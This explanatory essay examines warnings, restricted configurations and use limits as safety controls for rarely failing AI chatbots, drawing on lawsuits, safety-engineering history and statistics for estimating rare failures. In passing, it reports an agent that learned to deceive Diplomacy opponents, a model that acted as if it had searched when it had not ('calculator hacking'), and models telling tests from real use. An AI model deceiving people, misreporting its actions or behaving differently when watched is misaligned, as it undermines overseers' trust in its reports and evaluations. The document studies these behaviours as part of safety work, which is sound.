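# Warnings, restricted configurations and limits on use as safety controls for unpredictable AI products

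## Rare severe failures and the three controls

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot made by the US company OpenAI. People type questions or requests in ordinary language, about anything from a recipe or a tax form to a pain in the chest, and the software writes an answer. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users a week. That figure may be somewhat high, because the company's method can count a person with several accounts or devices more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

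Most of these conversations do no harm and many help, but a few seem to have gone badly wrong. In July 2026, CBS News reported on a man who accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard users who ask about their health (*ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*, reported that the advice concerned a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Three months later, Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, described a family's lawsuit over a woman's death. The family says ChatGPT had coached her to stop taking her epilepsy medication. These are plaintiffs' accounts, and OpenAI may rebut them.

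A rare severe failure is a fault that occurs in a very small share of uses and causes death, serious injury or comparable loss. The number of people it hurts depends on exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the product could fail, such as conversations, tasks or miles driven. If a product has a billion users, even a tiny failure rate can harm people regularly. A supplier who learns of such failures can withdraw the product or rebuild it. More often, suppliers take milder measures. They warn users, sell a restricted version, or limit what people may use the product for. The residual risk is the expected harm that remains after these steps, and how small it must be for the milder measures to be enough is an open question.

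### Why the failures are hard to predict

A chatbot's behaviour comes from training its underlying model on vast quantities of internet text and on feedback from human workers. Its developers don't set each answer the way an engineer sets the temperature at which a kettle switches off, so if it answers a question about epilepsy drugs wrongly, there is no line of code for a reviewer to read and correct. *Algorithmic Black Swans*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), gives examples of the unexpected behaviour that has followed. An AI agent trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. Code-writing models produce more bugs when the code they start from has bugs in it. Text generators can give toxic answers to harmless-looking prompts, so a supplier who tests only dangerous questions may miss some failures.

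The range of inputs makes this worse. A chatbot accepts any text, along with whatever came earlier in the conversation, and the same text does not always produce the same answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by giving a model the same query many times and recording the share of answers that showed some unwanted behaviour, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. For many queries it was below 1 per cent but above zero, and the model sometimes gave usable instructions for something dangerous even in response to queries it refused on most attempts. A tester who gets one safe answer to a question therefore cannot conclude that later answers to it will also be safe.

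Nor can testers ask very many questions, relatively speaking. Safety test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models handle billions a day. OpenAI's own researchers have tried to close some of the gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour. For most of the categories they tracked, the forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rates they later saw in use, which is good going. But the authors concede that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance that it does is about one in ten.)

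The team's largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", their name for the model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. For the later GPT-5.4, the team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 but found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think this was mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. Calculator hacking is a minor fault, but the forecast was this far off even though the team already knew about the behaviour, had a procedure for measuring it and had access to private usage data.

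Models can also recognise tests, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence about ordinary use than it looks. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, against about 5 per cent of real ones. This does not show that the model behaves worse when it does not detect a test.

"Unpredictable" can therefore mean more than one thing. Sometimes developers know the kind of failure and roughly how often it happens, but not which conversation it will happen in. Forecasting of such failures is improving. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to estimate the highest probability of eliciting a given behaviour among 90,000 queries, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But they had to specify the behaviour beforehand, which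 is impossible when nobody has thought of that kind of failure.

### The three controls

A warning is information a supplier gives to prevent harm by changing what the user does. For example, car manuals include a warning against reclining the front seat while the car is moving. The AI warning most people have seen is the notice near a chatbot's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important answers.

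A restricted configuration is a version or setting of a product that uses technical means to exclude some functions, actions or users. For example, the child lock on a car's rear door stops the inside handle from opening it. In an AI product, the supplier might place a classifier in front of the model, a separate AI system that sorts requests into categories and blocks the dangerous ones. Or the supplier might leave out a function, as with an email assistant that can draft messages but has no means of sending them.

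Use scoping means stating or enforcing what people may use a product for and under what conditions. For example, a maker may offer a medicine for adults only, or a chatbot's terms of use may rule out medical diagnosis. The scope covers the product's intended purpose, which is the use the supplier says it is meant for. Some uses outside the scope are foreseeable misuse, which the supplier did not intend but can reasonably expect. The scope is not always easy to maintain. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, and CBS News asked health and AI experts about its pros and cons in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). A supplier that invites people to upload their medical records can hardly treat questions about their medication as misuse.

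The categories partly overlap. A label that says "Not for medical use" sets a limit on use and may also work as a warning. An automated driving system that can be engaged only on motorways enforces a limit on use through a restricted configuration. Engineers call the conditions in which such a system is designed to work, such as road type and weather, its operational design domain. When judging safety, how a control works matters more than what it is called, and safety engineers have long ranked controls by how they work.

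### The order of controls

The rule is to remove a hazard by design first, guard against it second and warn about it last. Laughery and Wogalter, two psychologists who study warnings, illustrate it in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*. If a hair spray can work with a nonflammable propellant, the maker should use one. Where no such design is available, a guard keeps people away from the hazard. The guard may be a physical barrier or a procedure, such as requiring a punch press operator to press two switches, one with each hand, so that no fingers are under the piston when it stamps. They also count a doctor's prescription as a guard, since the patient cannot get the drug without it. Warnings come third because people may not see them, may not understand them, or may understand them and carry on anyway.

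This order was not obvious to the people who first worked on accident prevention. In early twentieth-century America, many industrial safety officers taught that guards could prevent only a few per cent of accidents and that education would prevent most of the rest by curing workmen of carelessness. Industrial hygienists, who dealt with dust and fumes, came to a different view. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1985) traces this view to the commentary on a 1938 American standard for protective equipment, whose drafters thought it obviously better to draw off the dust from granite cutting than to give the cutters masks. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defence. The National Safety Council, an American accident-prevention body, applied a similar ranking to injuries: first eliminate the hazard, then enclose or guard it, then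 train people to avoid it, and finally give them protective equipment. From 1971 the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, made the preference binding for many workplace exposures.

Later versions differ in detail. The current *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US occupational health institute, has five levels: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. In 1973, the injury researcher William Haddon listed ten strategies, from never creating the hazard to repairing the damage. In *Risk Reduction Strategies*, Jensen (2007) compared Haddon's list with its successors and found that Haddon's had no match for his own category of helping people perform safely, which includes warnings.

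All these lists reflect the observation that controls lower down depend more on what people do. A ventilation system protects everyone in the room, including the tired and the careless, while a respirator protects only its wearer, and only if it fits. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, by one estimate, hearing protectors cut noise by only about a third as much in real workplaces as in the laboratory. It also reported that where inspectors measured excessive exposure, they cited faults in the employer's respirator programme in 40 to 70 per cent of inspections. These figures are for protective equipment and can't be used to estimate how often chatbot warnings fail, but the warnings also depend on behaviour. The Office also noted that an employer who relies on a respirator as the main control has nothing to fall back on when it fails, a point that perhaps applies more directly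 to chatbot warnings.

The three controls for AI products have different places in this order, and a control's place can depend on how the supplier builds it.

| Control | Example | What has to go right | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice to check important answers | The user reads it, believes it and acts on it | Warn |
| Use scoping, stated only | Terms that rule out medical diagnosis | The user knows the limit and keeps to it | Warn |
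| Use scoping, enforced | A driving system that engages only on motorways | The system identifies the road correctly | Guard |
| Restricted configuration with a filter | A classifier that blocks dangerous requests | The classifier recognises the request | Guard |
| Restricted configuration with a function removed | An email assistant with no means of sending | The supplier really has removed the function | Partial redesign |

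The guards in this table can fail without anyone noticing. Engineering controls such as ventilation systems also fail, but somebody can notice a stopped fan. A classifier is a learned system, so it can miss a request for the same obscure reasons that led the chatbot to answer badly, and the miss may leave no sign. Removing a function is more reliable. The email assistant cannot send a ruinous message, whatever the model writes. A user can still copy the draft and send it, so this counts as only a partial redesign.

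### The case for milder controls

Suppliers sometimes use warnings or restrictions to avoid the work of redesign. Laughery and Wogalter describe a turkey fryer, a pot of hot oil on a tall three-legged stand that tips over when someone bumps it. The manual includes advice to keep children and pets away, but a fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would have made the stand steadier for little or no extra money.

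Many hazards are different from the turkey fryer's. Jensen points out that some things are useful because of the property that makes them dangerous, such as the teeth of a saw. A general chatbot is similar. Because it will attempt nearly anything, it can help with a question its makers never thought of, but it can also give bad advice on a subject they never tested. If a supplier made it refuse every question about health, that would prevent most of the bad answers, but also the good ones, including those that would have led someone to get to hospital in time.

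Warnings and restrictions also have the advantage of speed. A supplier can put up a notice in a day and switch off a function almost as fast, while retraining a model takes longer and may introduce new faults. Calculator hacking, for example, appeared with a new release. Older industries have had the same problem with substitutes. Manufacturers replaced petroleum naphtha with carbon tetrachloride, which turned out to be toxic. Even the strict workplace rules let employers use respirators while they install something better. But the interim measure has to end, and a supplier with a notice already in place may feel little pressure to do more.

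Milder controls also tend to cost less. OSHA once estimated that a group of industries would pay nearly $130 million a year to meet its lead standard with engineering controls, and about $78 million if it allowed respirators. Employers argued that they should be free to choose the cheaper method wherever it protected workers equally well. The argument is sound within that condition, but the Office of Technology Assessment replied that many kinds of protective equipment had not been shown to work in real workplaces, and OSHA's figures left out the productivity workers lose by wearing it. Part of the saving was therefore a cost shifted to workers. Instructing users to check every important answer similarly shifts work to them.

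Respect for adult choice is another reason to use warnings. Laughery and Wogalter say one purpose of a warning is to let people make an informed decision about a product, including whether to use it. Somebody who knows that a chatbot is sometimes wrong about medicine, and who cannot get a doctor's appointment for three weeks, may reasonably prefer to ask it anyway. Redesigning or withdrawing the product would make that decision for everybody. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how much the person knows about the risk. Most people are unaware of the danger of riding in a reclined car seat, though they understand it once somebody explains. This example also weakens the idea that only a warning can preserve a product's benefits. Designers have proposed an interlock that stops the car from driving off with the seat too far back and stops the seat from reclining while the engine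 runs. A tired driver could still pull over and sleep with the engine off.

The order of controls still applies, and it allows measures to be combined. A power station, for example, has both a fence and a warning sign. The case for milder controls is strongest when they actually reduce the harm and when redesign is impossible or slow, or would remove most of what people want from the product.

### Naming the hazard and avoiding it

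These controls work only if someone can identify the hazard and someone can avoid it. A warning against reclining a car seat while the car is moving meets both conditions, because the maker knows that the shoulder belt does not work on a passenger who is lying back, and the passenger can keep the seat upright. A restricted configuration makes the supplier, rather than the user, responsible for avoiding the hazard, but the supplier must still decide which requests to block or which functions to leave out. For limits on use to work, the supplier must know for which purposes or in which conditions the failures cluster, and the user or the software must detect when a particular use falls outside the limit.

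A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not identify a specific hazard. If the family's account is right, the woman with epilepsy would have had to know that she should reject this particular advice, and a person who knows that much about her medication has little reason to ask. A warning never to change the dose of a prescribed drug without calling the doctor would work better, because it identifies the danger and most patients are able to call. But the supplier can write that warning only after somebody has thought of the danger.

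## How many failures remain: rate, exposure and combined controls

Once somebody has thought of the danger and the supplier has put a control in place, some people will still come to harm. How many depends on the exposure, on the failure rate without controls, and on the share of failures that each control lets through. A control that averts 30 per cent of failures lets through 0.7 of them. The expected number is the product:

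expected severe failures = exposure × failure rate × share let through by the first control × share let through by the second, and so on

The residual risk is the number of failures that remain multiplied by the harm each one does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also defines risk as severity times frequency.

Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a week and fails severely in one of every 10 million. (All the figures in this example are made up.) Without controls, the supplier should expect 100 severe failures a week. A use limit that prevents 80 per cent of them leaves 20, a restricted configuration that prevents half of those leaves 10, and a warning that prevents 30 per cent of those 10 leaves 7. Seven is an average, so some weeks might have three and others twelve.

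This multiplication is correct only if the controls act independently, meaning each averts the same share of the failures the others miss as of all failures. That is doubtful here, because somebody who ignores the terms of use may well ignore the notice under the text box too. If everyone who breaks the use limit also ignores the warning, the warning adds nothing to the other two controls, and 10 failures remain. A supplier who tested the warning alone would still find that it averted 30 failures in 100, but all 30 would be among the 80 that the use limit averts anyway.

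| How the controls overlap | Calculation | Failures left per week |
|---|---|---|
| They act independently | 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 7 |
| Everyone who breaks the use limit ignores the warning | 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 | 10 |
| Whatever gets past the use limit gets past everything | 100 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 | 20 |

Overlap can also help the supplier. If the configuration blocks exactly the requests that people make in breach of the use limit, it could prevent all 20 failures that the limit lets through.

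*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how assuming independence can understate risk by a wide margin. An AI agent must get through two steps to complete a dangerous task, and one hidden condition, which holds with probability r, decides whether it gets through both. A tester who examines each step separately finds that the agent passes each with probability r, and may conclude that it passes both with probability r², but the true probability is r. If r is 1 per cent, the agent completes the task about once in 100 attempts, not once in 10,000 as the tester would estimate.

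Hidden conditions can affect a chatbot's controls too. Heavy slang, for example, might confuse both the model and its classifier. It therefore helps if controls work by different means. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards, some of them conventionally engineered, and Kolt wants regulators to use a portfolio of uncorrelated strategies. The supplier should also measure each control on the failures that got past the others, though if failures are very rare, there may be few to measure.

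### What a clean test can show

The formula requires a failure rate, but for a rare failure the supplier's evidence may be a test in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the rate from such a test. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with no failures, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

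To show that a chatbot fails less than once in 10 million conversations, the supplier therefore needs about 30 million trials without a failure. If the true rate were one in 10 million, that many trials would produce three failures on average, and only about 5 per cent of such tests would produce none. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the supplier needs about 47 million trials. Effective controls make this harder to show, because a lower failure rate takes more trials to confirm. If the three controls reduce the rate to seven in a billion, confirming it takes about 430 million trials.

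Drug researchers use the same rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial. For example, if none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has liver failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. The rule gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators also apply the rule to side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale, which can make these effects look more common than they are.

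In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates which claims about AI models a test of a given size can support. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 per cent takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses, so AdvBench, a public safety test with 520 prompts, is large enough. It is too small to check a supplier's claim to have halved a harm that used to occur once in 1,000 prompts. A 520-prompt run with no harmful responses is 0.77 times as likely if that claim is false as if it is true, so it provides almost no evidence for the claim. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

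Readers can do this arithmetic only if suppliers publish the number of trials, n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported rate of 0 per cent does not establish that the count was zero unless the number of trials or a rounding rule is also given. Some published counts also come from repeated attempts at one task, which cannot replace independent trials.

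When an agent can make many attempts at a task, the number of attempts a test result covers can depend heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps and a test in which the agent fails all ten attempts at each step. They want 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test result supports this claim for 169 to 185 attempts, depending on the method of calculation. If the agent keeps completed steps, the result supports it for only 10 attempts.

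A large supplier can easily collect 30 million conversations, since the chatbot in the example handles that many in about five hours. But a person or a program has to check them all, and in live use any failures affect real people. Physical products take longer to test. Regulators require catastrophic failures of passenger aircraft to be rarer than about one per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that predicting even a 50% chance of no failure in the next billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours beforehand, or about 115,000 years for one machine.

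Aircraft makers overcome this problem by studying the design. If their analysis makes them 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, a period of testing without failures can support a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. They can then start with a few aircraft and extend the prediction as flying hours without failures accumulate. The method requires a thorough understanding of how the system works internally, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for machine learning. A chatbot's supplier therefore cannot use it, and a supplier who releases a new model to all its users at once also gives up the chance to start gradually.

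### When the test differs from real use

The 3/n bound applies to the conditions of the test. Suppose all of a chatbot's severe failures occur in very long conversations, and such conversations are ten times as common in real use as in the test. Then 30 million trials without a severe failure show only that the real rate is below one in a million. The supplier can correct for the difference if it knows that long conversations are the problem, but if the failure is unpredictable, it probably doesn't know.

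Small differences in wording can matter as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a five in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, and a 1.5 in 1,000 chance for the worst rewrite, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone. A test set with only the original wording would have made the model look almost perfectly safe on this subject.

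Even a test built from real conversations leaves some out. The simulated deployments run by Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, every conversation with a file attached, so they would not cover a user who uploads blood test results and asks what to do about them. The researchers also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may account for some of this. A bound on a model's failure rate may therefore stop holding within a few months.

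The test must also detect the failures that occur. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If graders in a chatbot test notice only half of the severe failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the supplier needs 60 million trials.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

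Jones and colleagues tried to avoid such enormous tests by forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 or 90,000 queries.

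They tried this mainly on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across the sample sizes they tested, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

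But these conditions were artificial. Another AI model wrote the queries, and in most of the experiments the "behaviour" was a specific sentence or keyword, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so the experiments did not test how well the forecasts hold up when people ask different things. The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion conversations would take six.

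When p is tiny, measuring it for even one query takes many answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, which makes the rare answers more common and then corrects for the change. They alter the model's internal signals to produce a less safe version, collect answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the less safe version. A harmful answer that the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and their results generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model.

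In the same work, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once. When each was asked 10,000 times, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial chatbot, though the chatbot's supplier could. It also depends on an AI judge that may make mistakes, and the team tested it only on single questions, not long conversations.

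Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To do so, they used tiny models with one to four layers and estimated only how often a model would choose a particular next word or word fragment. They could check their estimates because earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of likelier ones, just as a one-in-a-billion chance can be split into nine successive one-in-ten chances.

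Some of the older methods Parulekar and Liu tested often returned zero for the rarest events, which a supplier could easily mistake for no risk. Another consistently overestimated. Their own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated scored best. A supplier worried about deaths might reasonably choose it and accept some false alarms.

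The simulated deployments by Williams and colleagues avoid extrapolation by replaying real conversations on a large scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, and says the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure in one of every 10 million conversations is at least 50 times rarer than that. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and changes of that size are the ones a supplier most needs to know about.

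Testers can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling prompts at random. Kaur calculates that if a search succeeded against 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of safe ones, one run would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. These rates are illustrative, and a real search may not distinguish unsafe models from safe ones so well. A search can establish that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how often users will encounter it. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice.

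### Rates of distress among users

All of these methods estimate how often a model produces a bad answer, but a user must believe the answer and act on it before it causes an injury. The best-known published rates for ChatGPT are even less direct, because they count users who show signs of a possible crisis rather than bad answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations that included explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million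 people, with some overlap.

These figures measure distress among users, not failures of the product. They would be much the same if ChatGPT had answered every one of these people perfectly. They belong under exposure in the formula because they are a rough count of the people for whom a bad answer could be most dangerous. Estimating the number of severe failures also requires the share of these people who receive a bad answer and the share of bad answers that lead to harm.

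OpenAI did not publish either share. It estimated that its recent changes had cut undesired answers about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, but gave no starting rate for ordinary use. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, the new model's answers met the company's standard 91 per cent of the time. Applying the remaining 9 per cent to 1.2 million people would be a mistake, because OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a companion document, warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

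The counts of distressed users are also uncertain, because detection systems make mistakes, and these distort the count more when distress is rare. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is in crisis, and a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of people in crisis and 99 per cent of people who are not. Among a million users, it would flag 99 of the 100 in crisis and 9,999 who were not, so about 1 per cent of the flags would be right. A supplier who uses a classifier to count severe failures has the same problem.

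### Severity and acceptable rates

So far this section has counted every severe failure equally. When failures differ in size, an average can hide the most important differences between products. Suppose a medical chatbot injures 100 people a week, one at a time. An AI agent that helps to run a power grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of causing a blackout that injures a million people, and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is 100 injuries a week in both cases. After ten years the chatbot will have injured about 52,000 people, but there is a 95 per cent chance that the agent will have injured no one.

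By the rule of three, the weekly chance of a blackout could still be as high as 0.6 per cent after 520 weeks without one. At that rate, the expected number of injuries would be 5,800 a week, though somebody who estimated the agent's risk from that record would probably put it at zero. A good record is very weak evidence about a failure that can cause more harm than all the others together, so the supplier also needs evidence about how that failure could happen.

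Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should put more weight on worst-case outcomes, partly because conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. But if the imagined disaster is large enough, even an invented probability can justify almost any restriction. Regulators could limit this problem by setting a separate maximum failure rate for each level of severity, so that a large number of harmless uses cannot offset a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest rates of this kind, which they describe as speculative: one failure in a billion for fatal accidents in aircraft and cars, and one in a trillion for threats to humanity's existence.

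Regulators derive the aircraft figure from the requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. Such a fleet makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of roughly one failure per billion hours. The same method can be applied to the imaginary chatbot, which has 52 billion conversations a year. If society would tolerate one death a year from it, the acceptable rate is one death per 52 billion conversations. With the three controls acting independently, the chatbot would still have 364 severe failures a year.

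Another approach is to compare the product with whatever people would use otherwise. American roads have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so self-driving cars with one death per billion miles would be about ten times safer than human drivers. But Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought the public would not accept this. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think the target may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. A medical chatbot would be compared with a search engine, a relative's advice or no advice at all, and the comparison should count the people the chatbot helps as well as those it harms.

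British safety practice also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A risk above a certain ceiling is intolerable whatever the benefits. Below the ceiling, the supplier must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The turkey fryer's supplier could therefore not justify the three-legged stand by pointing to a low accident rate. Similarly, a chatbot supplier with an acceptable failure rate would still have to make any inexpensive change that prevented some of the remaining failures.

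## How a warning prevents harm and where it breaks

A supplier who counts on a warning to prevent 30 per cent of severe failures needs a basis for that figure. One way to estimate it is to trace the steps between the supplier issuing the warning and the user acting on it, and work out how many people fail to complete each step.

### From the label to the action

Psychologists who study warnings often use the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which Wogalter and others introduced in 1999. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, explain that a warning travels from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label or a letter, to a receiver. The receiver has to pay attention to it, understand it, hold beliefs that fit with it, feel motivated to comply, and then comply. Mayhorn and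 Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, add that processing continues to the next stage only if nothing blocks it.

In simplified form, a warning prevents harm only if it reaches the user and the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. If each of these five steps succeeds for 80 per cent of the people who completed the previous one, the warning prevents about a third of the harm (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If only 20 per cent of readers understand the text and the other four steps still succeed 80 per cent of the time, it prevents about 8 per cent. Bigger lettering that made everyone notice the warning would raise the original figure only from 33 to 41 per cent. To prevent 90 per cent of the harm, every step would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

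Real values for these percentages are hard to get. Testing each step separately would not be enough, because steps can overlap just as controls can. If 80 per cent of users pass each test, anywhere from none to 80 per cent might pass them all. Wogalter and colleagues note that very few warnings in real use have been tested at all. They would prefer researchers to measure whether people comply, but such experiments can be expensive or dangerous, so many researchers ask people what they would do or test what they remember.

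A warning can fail at each step. A leaflet may stay in the box, or the product may pass to a second owner without it. Whether people notice a warning depends heavily on where it is. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were working with. Whether people understand a warning depends on its wording. "Severe lung injury can result" explains the hazard better than "You could be injured". Standards bodies accept that many people will not understand a warning symbol. The international standard requires 67 per cent of the public to understand a symbol, and the American standard requires 85 per cent.

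Whether people believe a warning depends on their experience. People who have been injured by a consumer product, or who know someone who has, say they would take more precautions than other people do. Those who have used a product for years without trouble tend to think it is less hazardous. Someone who believes a warning may still be unable to act on it, for example if an employer tells workers to wear respirators but hasn't bought any.

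### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in a person's attention to a repeated signal. Wogalter and colleagues report that the more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it. Someone who has encountered the same warning a hundred times without being harmed has some reason to expect no harm the next time, so their inattention is not simply carelessness.

The rarer a failure is, the more easily people learn to ignore warnings about it, because they keep seeing the warning without the failure. If a chatbot fails severely in one of every 10 million conversations and shows the same notice in all of them, a person who has ten conversations a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for a severe failure.

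Suppliers can slow habituation by changing a warning's content or appearance. In an experiment with alcohol labels, people who saw several warnings in rotation learned more about the hazards than people who saw a single design. A familiar warning can still remind people of the hazard after they have stopped reading the text.

It is still unclear how much habituation weakens product labels in general. *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) pooled studies of how often people encountered a warning. More frequent exposure went with slightly stronger effects (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but this could have been chance. The studies covered mostly very low or very high frequencies, so they would have missed any point in between at which more repetition starts to weaken a warning's effect.

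### The cisapride case

Janssen Pharmaceutica began selling the heartburn drug cisapride in the United States in 1993, under the name Propulsid. It soon became clear that the drug could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in some patients. Doctors could identify most of these patients in advance. *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists three groups: people taking a medicine that interferes with how the body breaks down cisapride, such as the antibiotic erythromycin; people taking a medicine that itself affects heart rhythm; and people with a disease that makes such disturbances more likely.

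A warning about cisapride therefore had a very good chance of working. The hazard was specific, the consequence was grave, and the readers were doctors and pharmacists. In June 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, declared the drug contraindicated for all three groups, meaning that they should not take it. The FDA had the contraindication added to the boxed warning on the label, and Janssen sent a letter to health professionals.

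Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared the year before this action with the year after it, using the medical records of 24,840 cisapride users from the first year and 22,459 from the second. The patients came from two managed care organisations and one state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. After the warning, the share of users with a contraindication fell from 26 to 24 per cent at the first managed care organisation, from 30 to 28 per cent at the second and from 60 to 58 per cent in the Medicaid programme. The reductions were also minor among new users, so doctors' reluctance to take the drug away from patients already doing well on it does not fully explain the result. Smalley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's action had no material effect.

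By the end of 1999, reports of heart-rhythm abnormalities in people using cisapride had risen to 341, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). These reports do not prove that the drug was the cause, but most involved patients with known risk factors. In January 2000 Janssen Pharmaceutica (2000) wrote to doctors again about further changes to the boxed warning. Gottlieb's *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort* (2000) reported that doctors were now to try other treatments first and to check the patient's heart with an electrocardiogram.

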